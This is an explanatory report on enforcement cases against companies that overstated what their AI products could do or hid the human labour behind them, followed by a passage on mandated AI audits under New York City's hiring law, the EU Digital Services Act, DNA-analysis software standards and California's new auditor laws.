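Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, at $49 a month for unlimited use, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the underlying model. Students in Norway had developed it for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the tool had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays, and that it could also recognise text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4.

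The 98.3% figure came from the students' test on academic writing. They had also publicly posted results for other kinds of text. On those, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The model's measured accuracy was 74.5%, far below the advertised 98%. News reports often give the accuracy as 53%, as the FTC did in its April 2025 press release, but 53.2% is the detection rate, the share of AI-written texts the model identified. If half the test texts were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model must have classified about 96% of the human-written texts correctly.

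That would give a false-positive rate of about 4%. The FTC warned that detectors can lead to false accusations of cheating against students, and 4% would be a serious rate for that use. But the model's main weakness was missing AI text. The 53.2% was the relevant figure for many of Workado's customers, who wanted to know whether their AI-written marketing copy would pass as human.

Workado can still sell a detector under the order. According to the FTC, the company must have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about the detector's effectiveness when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence.

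### IntelliVision's missing tests

IntelliVision sold face-recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on "millions of faces". In the FTC's case, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, investigators used a different kind of evidence for each claim.

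They checked the accuracy claim against public results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms. In December 2023 those algorithms were not among the 100 best at recognising when two photographs showed the same person. That result contradicts the advertisement, but it doesn't show that the software was bad.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claim about bias. The public results also showed error rates that varied by sex and region of birth. No company could prove zero bias, since a finite test can only show that any gap is probably smaller than some amount.

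Training records undermined the third claim. IntelliVision had used images of about 100,000 people, then used software to generate multiple variants of those images. The company might have had millions of images, but not millions of different faces. Someone with black-box access could have measured the error rates but not counted the people in the training set.

### Evolv's scanners and an "independent" test

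Evolv's walk-through scanners use electromagnetic fields to look for concealed weapons. By late 2024 they were in more than 800 American schools. Evolv advertised that visitors didn't need to empty their pockets, and that AI made the scanners more accurate than metal detectors and cut labour costs by 70%. The FTC called the difference between the scanners and metal detectors "solely a marketing distinction" in a complaint quoted by Inside Global Tech.

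In October 2022, an Evolv scanner missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. The FTC alleged that school officials then raised the sensitivity and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means half of the people without weapons set off the alarm, a school with 1,000 unarmed pupils would have to stop about 500 of them every morning. Evolv had promised both detection and speed, but a setting that caught more knives also slowed the queue.

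The second charge concerned a test report that Evolv promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegations that Evolv had helped the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security design the test, worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A school reading the finished report could not have known what earlier drafts contained without access to those drafts or the correspondence.

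Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the fundamental effectiveness of its technology, according to PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*. That is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which alleged that the scanners did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings. The company could still sell the scanners, and it won 70 new customers in the second quarter of 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026).

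### An error rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' care. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same limit. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton called the figures "likely inaccurate" and announced a settlement with the company that he described as the first of its kind. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

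Verifying a rate that low would take a lot of work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The result would also depend on what counts as "severe", and changing reviewers' instructions can greatly change the error rate, as Fox and colleagues found with medical scribes.

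Paxton did not publish a competing measurement, so the case doesn't establish the true rate. Under the settlement, Pieces must either define such metrics in its marketing and explain how it calculates them, or hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising in line with the findings. A hospital with those definitions could at least judge what the company had counted.

### Human labour presented as automation

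Accuracy tests rarely expose hidden human labour, so investigators look for internal statistics, staffing records and witnesses.

The shopping app Nate offered to complete purchases on any retailer's website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI handled the whole checkout except in "edge cases". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. Its announcement, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed purchases by hand.

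Nate had an internal dashboard showing the automation rate. According to the indictment, Saniger restricted access to it, told staff to keep the rate secret and described the data as a trade secret. Companies often have legitimate reasons to keep performance data confidential, so secrecy alone would be weak evidence of fraud. The secrecy matters more if prosecutors can prove that Saniger knew the rate while telling investors something else, because criminal fraud requires intent.

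According to the indictment, Nate used some automation as well as human workers. It had bought AI technology and employed data scientists to develop it. In late 2021 its engineers built bots to automate some purchases, although Saniger had told investors that the company did not use "dumb bots". These bots were allegedly not the AI that Nate had advertised.

The SEC filed a parallel civil case. Both the SEC and the prosecutors allege that Nate raised about $42 million through false statements, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and SEC send warning on "AI washing"* (2025). Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 and can live in Spain under the bond terms, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The law firm Quinn Emanuel calls the prosecution the first real test of how fraud law applies to AI disclosures.

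A jury has convicted a founder over a similar claim about automation. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* reports that Japheth Dillman falsely told investors that a cryptocurrency company's automatic trading platform was running. His co-founder testified for the prosecution under a plea agreement. The case was about trading software rather than AI, but it shows how an insider's testimony can help settle whether a product existed.

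#### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. In a settled order of January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors in two ways. At first, it did not disclose that all the units it had deployed commercially ran on another company's speech recognition. Later, it claimed that its own version eliminated the need for human order-taking, when most orders still required human help.

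Presto had advertised that the system completed more than 95% of orders without human intervention. The company later reworded the claim to refer to intervention by restaurant staff. In 2023 it disclosed that remote workers in countries such as the Philippines assisted with more than 70% of orders.

Both figures can be true because they cover different people. A restaurant manager who wants to free up an employee may care only about the first. An investor needs the second, because a company that pays a remote worker to help with most orders will have much higher costs as it grows than one whose software works alone.

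Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC's AI cases apply old disclosure principles to a new industry. The first came in March 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. Having people check or finish a machine's work is legal and often sensible, but companies get into trouble when they hide it from potential investors or customers.

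#### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out system uses cameras and shelf sensors to track what shoppers take, then charges them after they leave, so they don't have to stop at a till. The Information's reporting on the system's human reviewers attracted wide attention in April 2024, as Amazon removed the system from its larger American grocery shops. The news site had reported that people reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, far above an internal target of 50, and that more than 1,000 people in India worked on the system.

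Amazon called this account inaccurate. It said the workers mainly labelled video to improve the model and checked only a small minority of shopping visits, when the system could not confidently determine the purchases.

The two accounts may describe different tasks. If reviewers watch recordings to produce training data after customers have been charged, the software could still have calculated the bills by itself. If customers are charged only after a reviewer responds, the reviewers are doing part of the checkout. Logs showing how many receipts were held for review, and how many of those the reviewers changed, could settle the dispute. Without them, the reported figure is good reason to doubt that checkout was fully automated in 2022, but it doesn't show that people in India watched every shopper and wrote out the bill.

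#### The Builder.ai story

Builder.ai, a London company that had raised more than $450 million, offered to make apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha. After the company collapsed in May 2025, a story spread online that Natasha had been 700 engineers in India pretending to be a chatbot.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, at first repeated the story but, after speaking to former employees, reported that it was wrong. The company had a real engineering team that built tools on top of commercial language models. It also used many outside developers to build customers' apps, not to type a chatbot's replies.

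The story had some basis. In 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Builder.ai, then called Engineer.ai, exaggerated how much of its app-building was automated and relied mostly on human engineers. But the company collapsed in 2025 after it cut its 2024 revenue figure from about $220 million to roughly $55 million and a lender seized most of its cash. The former employees' account is more plausible than the viral one, though they had an interest in defending their work. Their account doesn't establish how much of each app the software produced.

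### New cases and withdrawn orders

Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold local businesses a service called Active Listening. They said that an AI system picked up relevant conversations through phones and other smart devices, then sent advertisements to the people who had spoken. In a 2026 case, the FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists that the firms had bought from data brokers and resold at a markup.

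The firms also claimed that consumers had opted in by accepting their apps' terms of service. The FTC did not accept this as consent. If Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting people's conversations on that basis would itself have broken the law.

CMG and its partners agreed to pay $930,000, and the orders became final in August 2026. For 20 years, FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance, PPC Land (2026) reports. For five years after they last use an advertising claim, the firms must also keep any test or analysis that contradicts it, so the FTC can inspect those records too.

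The FTC has withdrawn at least one earlier AI order. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a writing tool, of giving subscribers the means to produce fake customer reviews. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to reconsider orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC reopened the case and vacated the order, criticising the breadth of the charge that Rytr had provided the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, according to DLA Piper (2026).

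The withdrawal has limited bearing on advertising claims, because the FTC had objected to what Rytr's customers could do with the tool and had not accused the company of overstating the tool's abilities. Since the change of administration, the agency has finalised the order against Workado and brought the case against CMG. It also charged CMG's two partners with supplying the means of deception, because they had given CMG misleading marketing materials.

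Court rulings may limit the FTC more. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the legal provision later used against Evolv allows only forward-looking orders, not refunds. The Evolv settlement therefore let certain schools cancel the rest of their contracts but did not return what they had already paid. Ferguson, who became chairman in 2025, supported that remedy but said it was at "the very edge" of the FTC's authority. In March 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that the FTC had issued through its in-house court against the software company Intuit. PPC Land doubts that the ruling extends to negotiated settlements, but the ruling could make companies less willing to settle.

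| Company | Authority | Latest outcome | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces | Texas attorney general | Settlement, September 2024 | None |
| Evolv | FTC | Court order, December 2024 | None; some schools could cancel contracts |
| IntelliVision | FTC | Final order, January 2025 | None |
| Presto | SEC | Settled order, January 2025 | None |
| DoNotPay | FTC | Final order, February 2025 | $193,000 |
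| Workado | FTC | Final order, August 2025 | None |
| Rytr | FTC | Order vacated, December 2025 | None |
| Nate's founder | Federal prosecutors and SEC | Not-guilty plea, December 2025 | – |
| CMG and partners | FTC | Final orders, August 2026 | $930,000 |

### Reading a complaint as evidence

The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, which is a much lower standard than proof at trial. Most of these companies settled without admitting the allegations, so no judge or jury weighed the evidence. A company may settle because the allegations are true, or because a settlement with no fine costs less than a lawsuit.

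The allegations against Workado and IntelliVision deserve more confidence than those about Nate's dashboard and Evolv's influence over its test report, which rest on records that outsiders can't examine. Anyone can compare Workado's advertisement with the students' published results, and IntelliVision's ranking is public. But an agency can misdescribe its own evidence, as the Workado press release did, so the complaint is a better source for the numbers.

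Enforcement cases don't show what share of AI companies mislead their customers, because agencies pursue claims that look harmful, blatant or easy to disprove, and they rarely announce that a company's evidence was sound. The FTC could estimate the share by demanding evidence from a random sample of AI vendors. In 1971, it began something similar by ordering companies across whole industries, starting with carmakers, to submit evidence for their advertising claims.

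## Audits required by law

The FTC chooses which companies to investigate, usually after they have made a doubtful claim. A law can instead require every organisation that uses a certain kind of system to have it audited each year. New York City passed such a law for hiring software in 2021. Researchers and state auditors have since examined its results, so it offers better evidence than most such laws on whether compulsory AI audits work.

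### What New York City requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers tools that use statistics, machine learning or AI to score or screen people for a job or a promotion. An employer may use such a tool in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 5, 2023.

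DCWP's rules narrow the law's scope. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law applies if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters give the score and the CV equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

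Covered employers must post a summary of the latest audit on their websites. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool, which characteristics it assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation, though the city's rules don't require them to offer an alternative process. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues describe two versions of the calculation in *Auditing the Audits*. If the tool selects people, the auditor uses each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Either way, the auditor has to calculate the ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined.

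Suppose a tool screens 800 applicants, all of them Black or white. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Applicants | Recommended | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| White men | 300 | 126 | 42% | 0.84 |
| Black women | 100 | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

One of the law's strengths is that it requires figures for sex and race combined. The tool looks fair by sex alone, since it recommended 185 of 400 women and 171 of 400 men, a ratio of 0.92 for men. It recommended 276 of 600 white applicants and 80 of 200 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.87 by race alone. Only the combined figures show that it recommended Black women much less often than white women, though with 100 Black women in the sample, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 0.52 to 0.94.

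The law sets no minimum ratio. This employer could publish its table, including the 0.70, and go on using the tool. Federal and state discrimination law would still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer might use the table as evidence. That risk gives employers a reason to decide that the audit law doesn't cover their tools.

### What the audit leaves out

Impact ratios don't measure whether the people a tool picks can do the job, and Local Law 144 doesn't require any test that does, so an employer could comply fully while using a tool that is useless for finding qualified candidates.

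The required categories also leave out age, disability and pregnancy, although employers have long discriminated on those grounds. Gerchick and colleagues cite a study of public comments on the law that found industry lobbying helped narrow both the categories and the definition of a covered tool. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues replace the city's term "bias audit" with "disparate impact audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

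The rule for scoring tools can hide bias even within those categories, because employers rarely use the median score as the cutoff. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, the best possible. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, then 16% of the men and 4% of the women get interviews, a ratio of 0.25 that the published audit would not include.

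### Few employers publish an audit

Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year, until November 2024, and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report they cite estimates that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, and such software often includes automated screening.

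These numbers don't show how many employers were breaking the law. Some don't hire in New York, and others use software that only stores applications. An employer may also have decided, correctly or not, that its recruiters never give the tool's output the most weight. Outsiders can't check, because the employer doesn't have to publish that decision or explain it to anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of an audit is evidence of neither compliance nor violation.

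Applicants have trouble finding even the audits that exist. The city keeps no public collection of them, and employers put them in different parts of their websites. Some employers replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so the old results disappeared. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023 but could identify a 2024 successor for only 13 of them, although the law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use.

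### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits by 11 firms. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team published its data and code.

Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' finding that 96% of the ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8, because each of those reports contained about 30 ratios. If 4% of ratios are low and scattered at random, about 70% of reports with 30 ratios will include at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also be due to chance, particularly in small groups.

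Every low ratio came from a comparison by race, or by race and sex combined. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

The auditors also calculated ratios differently. Under the law's definition, no ratio can be higher than 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups to compare. Leaving out a small group that has the highest selection rate raises every other group's ratio.

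#### Missing applicants

Many applicants don't give their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, far more people were missing this information than were included in the calculation.

To estimate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that each group could have had:

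lowest rate = known selected ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

highest rate = (known selected + missing applicants) ÷ (known applicants + missing applicants)

Suppose another 50 people in the invented example applied without giving their race or sex. If all 50 were Black women and the tool rejected every one, its selection rate for Black women would be 35 ÷ 150, or 23%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.70 to 0.47. If the tool recommended all 50, the rate would be 85 ÷ 150, or 57%, and the ratio would rise to 1.13.

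In the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were of unknown race or sex, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure counts all of these applicants as members of every group at once, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the share fell to 28%. The figures show that many of the audits can't support the claim that a tool met the four-fifths rule, but they don't estimate how many tools are biased.

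#### Data from somewhere else

An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes little or no data about its own applicants, even though employers set different cut-offs and recruit for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports on HireVue tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted. They think the reports probably drew on the same analyses, but someone who read only one of them could not have known this.

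If there is too little real data, the law also allows auditors to use test data, as 16% of the reports did. One auditor generated fake scores with a random-number function. Random scores don't favour any group, so such an audit will tend to give good results whatever the tool does. In another audit, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

Companies still made strong claims based on audits with these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

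### One violation or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcing the law. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one violation. The comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and so benefits from stricter enforcement. Nobody has fully investigated the 17, and one company may account for several of them. Still, the gap between one and 17 is hard to explain by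 differences in judgement alone. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

The review probably understates the problem because DCWP took all 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had made of employers with published audits. Checking those employers could not have identified companies that should have published an audit but hadn't.

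DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find such companies. The comptroller's staff tested this system by calling the city's 311 helpline with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. DCWP said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it was unlikely to get much if most complaints didn't reach it. Candidates may also not realise that software rejected them, especially if the employer ignored its duty to tell them.

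DCWP accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to record complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly, monitor whether companies renew them each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. Citing limited resources, it declined to look into why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified.

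WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has increased the budget and staff of its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) and created a research and analytics division there. The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the FTC. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use before DCWP asks. A larger agency could check more employers, but the law would still let employers decide whether it covers them.

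### A vendor that looks fair until the jobs are separated

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, the study of pymetrics data, shows how much a pooled audit can miss. Pymetrics gave the researchers, mostly at Stanford University, records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The company had no right to edit or block the findings.

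Applicants play games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and trust. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current staff in a role from people chosen at random from its own database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5. On average, it did not recommend 42% of applications, and employers are unlikely to consider those further.

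The researchers calculated impact ratios for all applications together, then for each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. In the table, adverse impact means a statistically significant ratio below 0.8.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Impact ratio, all positions pooled | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
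| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Same, corrected for the number of tests | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The pooled ratios are all well above 0.8. But after a correction that limits false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, 82 of the 772 positions still had adverse impact against Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Positions with adverse impact against Asian applicants received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If pymetrics had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most-selected group in these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have advanced.

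Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions. According to the paper, 31% of Black applicants did, and 26% is the share of applications.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a large gap in one of them. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for warehouse work, and another 100 of each apply for a job in finance. A vendor recommends 60 Black and 50 white applicants for the warehouse, and 30 Black and 50 white applicants for finance. Overall, it recommends 45% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. For the finance job alone, the ratio is 0.60.

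A New York audit could have the same flaw. The researchers say that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between pooled and separate ratios, and that its worked example appears to merge data from different employers and jobs. American employment guidelines call for assessing adverse impact separately for each job. Vendors already hold the data, so the city could require separate ratios with little extra work, although many positions would have too few applicants for a reliable result.

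Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, said in a *Q&A* interview (Smith, 2026) that she was surprised by how much bias they found, because the vendor's published audits had shown no measurable bias. She thinks buyers tend to accept such audits without question. Pymetrics had also passed a code inspection it funded at Northeastern University. The audits and the researchers' findings can both be correct, because the company ran its fairness tests on earlier players, not on the applicants for each job.

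The study doesn't show that any employer broke New York's law. The data end before DCWP began enforcement, and many of the applicants lived abroad. About 60% didn't give their race. An employer can also defend adverse impact by arguing that its test predicts job performance. The researchers had no job performance data, so they could not judge that defence.

#### Rejection everywhere

The study also examined whether a vendor used by many employers might reject the same person from every job, a harm that an audit of one employer's tool would miss. Of the people who applied for four positions, pymetrics recommended 10% for none of them. If each decision had been independent, with a 42% chance of rejection, the figure would have been about 3%. Pymetrics stores game results for 330 days and reuses them, so one poor performance can count against someone in several applications.

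The researchers compared this with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the number of applicants whom every company rejected was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants vary in ability, and a weak candidate might fail everywhere even if every employer used a different test.

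Pymetrics also did not shut anyone out completely. When the company ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants don't know which models would recommend them, and the researchers estimate that they would have to apply for 25 jobs to be 99.9% sure of at least one recommendation.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

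The European Union's Digital Services Act requires much broader audits. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act, which include handling complaints, explaining how it recommends content, and assessing and reducing risks to society. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises.

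In these audits, unlike those in New York, the auditor gives an overall opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, the auditor must recommend changes, and the company has a month to explain how it will carry them out or why it won't. The company also has to publish the report, though it can remove confidential information.

The first reports came out in late 2024. Accounting and consulting firms wrote many of them. EY audited Google and Meta, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, which also wrote a fifth of the New York reports collected by Gerchick and colleagues, audited Wikipedia. Each auditee chose and paid its auditor, so these are second-party audits. The Act limits conflicts of interest. An auditor can't have sold the auditee related services in the previous year, can't audit it for more than ten years in a row, and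 can't accept a fee that depends on the result.

Some of the EU's tests are broader than New York's but less precise. For example, the Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they identify. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has written a risk assessment and assigned staff to each risk. Showing that a change to a recommendation system made teenagers safer is much harder, and would take the kind of experiment or outcome data described in earlier sections. A positive opinion on this duty could therefore mean that a measure worked, or only that the company documented it, and readers have to check what the auditor tested to find out which.

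### DNA software that meets the standard

Forensic laboratories have the same trouble with a technical standard. Many use software to analyse samples that contain several people's DNA. The software compares a crime-scene sample with a suspect's DNA and calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if the suspect did not.

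A laboratory must test the software under its own conditions before using it in criminal cases. *ASB 018*, a standard published in 2020, sets out what those tests should involve. In the federal case *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with such standards as a reason to admit the software's results.

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines five test reports from four American laboratories, all on the program STRmix. It concludes that all five could count as compliant, even though the tests fell well short of what the standard was meant to achieve.

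The most serious gap concerns the analyst, who has to estimate how many people contributed to the sample before running the software. A wrong estimate can distort the result. Laboratories in Florida and Maryland ran their tests with the true number, which nobody knows in a real case. New York City's laboratory used analysts' estimates in its 2021 tests, and the estimates were too low for 25 of the 40 five-person samples. The software then gave results that wrongly suggested some contributors hadn't contributed. The laboratory wrote that a trained analyst would notice such results and correct them, but it hadn't tested whether analysts do.

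Some of the samples were also easier than those in real cases. Relatives share much of their DNA, which makes the software more likely to implicate the wrong person. Only two of the five reports describe mixtures made to test for this.

The standard was meant to make laboratories find out where the software fails and set limits on its use. None of the five reports sets such limits. Judges in at least two federal cases have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested. Without a stated range, a defence lawyer has much less basis for challenging a result.

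The researchers blame the wording of the standard. It requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain issues, which they can do in a sentence without running a test. But the researchers deliberately read each requirement as permissively as possible, and a strict inspector might have failed some of the reports. Three of the five reports were written before the standard existed, and only Maryland's report claims to meet it. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this software. Their study is good evidence that the standard allows poor tests, but it can't show how common those tests are, because at least 91 American laboratories use STRmix and the public collection the researchers searched held only these five reports.

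### What is in force in December 2026

| Law | Status | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | In force | Yearly, for hiring and promotion tools |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | In force | Yearly, for the largest platforms and search engines |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Not required for most hiring tools |
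| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Auditors must register from January 1, 2029 |

The EU's AI Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Its requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them. They will now apply to hiring tools from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Even then, most developers of hiring software will assess their own compliance rather than undergo independent audits like those New York requires.

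California has started by setting rules for auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that these organisations can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

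The provisions of California's new AI laws that Xinhua describes regulate who may conduct an audit but don't require any company to commission one, although the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now have their systems audited. In *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, de Boer also points out that the laws don't yet subject any model to an audit. Their effect will depend on whether other state laws require audits.

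The definition of a covered audit also seems to exclude tests by outsiders. A journalist who sends a hiring tool pairs of CVs is testing its outputs, not assessing the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A broader definition could have made it illegal for an unregistered reporter to repeat ProPublica's work on COMPAS.

### The case for and against mandates

Cathy O'Neil has said that the companies with the most destructive algorithms would never hire her, which is a strong argument for compulsory audits. When audits are voluntary, auditors mostly examine systems whose owners expect to do well. A legal mandate can extend audits to other systems, and it gives auditors steady work and a legal right to information. Local Law 144 has already produced enough public audits for outsiders to find that many of them are weak.

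The pymetrics study shows how easily auditors could lose voluntary access. The company chose to share its data with the researchers, who worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right to data on hiring tools, as the Digital Services Act does for large platforms.

Opponents of mandates object partly to their cost. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws because they would create separate state rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws and called for mandatory national safety requirements.

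A more serious objection is that required audits can give false assurance. A mandate specifies what companies must measure, and they have little reason to measure anything else. Buyers and applicants may then mistake the result for a general certificate of quality. A vendor can truthfully say that its tool has had an independent bias audit, even if the auditor used random scores or merged thousands of different jobs. If that persuades an employer to skip its own checks, applicants could be worse off than with no audit, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

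This is a good argument against narrow tests, but a weaker one against compulsory access and publication, which have been the most useful parts of New York's law. The city could keep those parts and correct many of the faults by requiring audits to report each job separately and use the employer's real cut-off, and by collecting every audit in one public archive. Gerchick and colleagues recommend such an archive, with old audits preserved and the data machine-readable.

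Better audits would not help when employers decide that the law doesn't apply to them. The city could require any employer that screens applicants with software it considers exempt to file a short statement explaining why. DCWP could then check a random sample of the statements instead of waiting for complaints from applicants who may never learn that a tool assessed them.

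## What surveys and interviews show about auditors' independence and access

Companies that need an audit under New York's hiring law or the EU's Digital Services Act generally choose and pay the auditor. Published reports seldom show how this affected the audit, such as whether the client withheld data or asked for changes. Researchers have tried to find out by asking auditors.

### Who has taken part in an audit

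*Who Audits the Auditors?*, by Sasha Costanza-Chock and two colleagues, lists 438 people at 189 organisations involved in AI auditing. The researchers interviewed ten leading figures and sent all the organisations a survey, which 152 people answered. The questions covered auditors' methods, the obstacles they met and the regulation they wanted.

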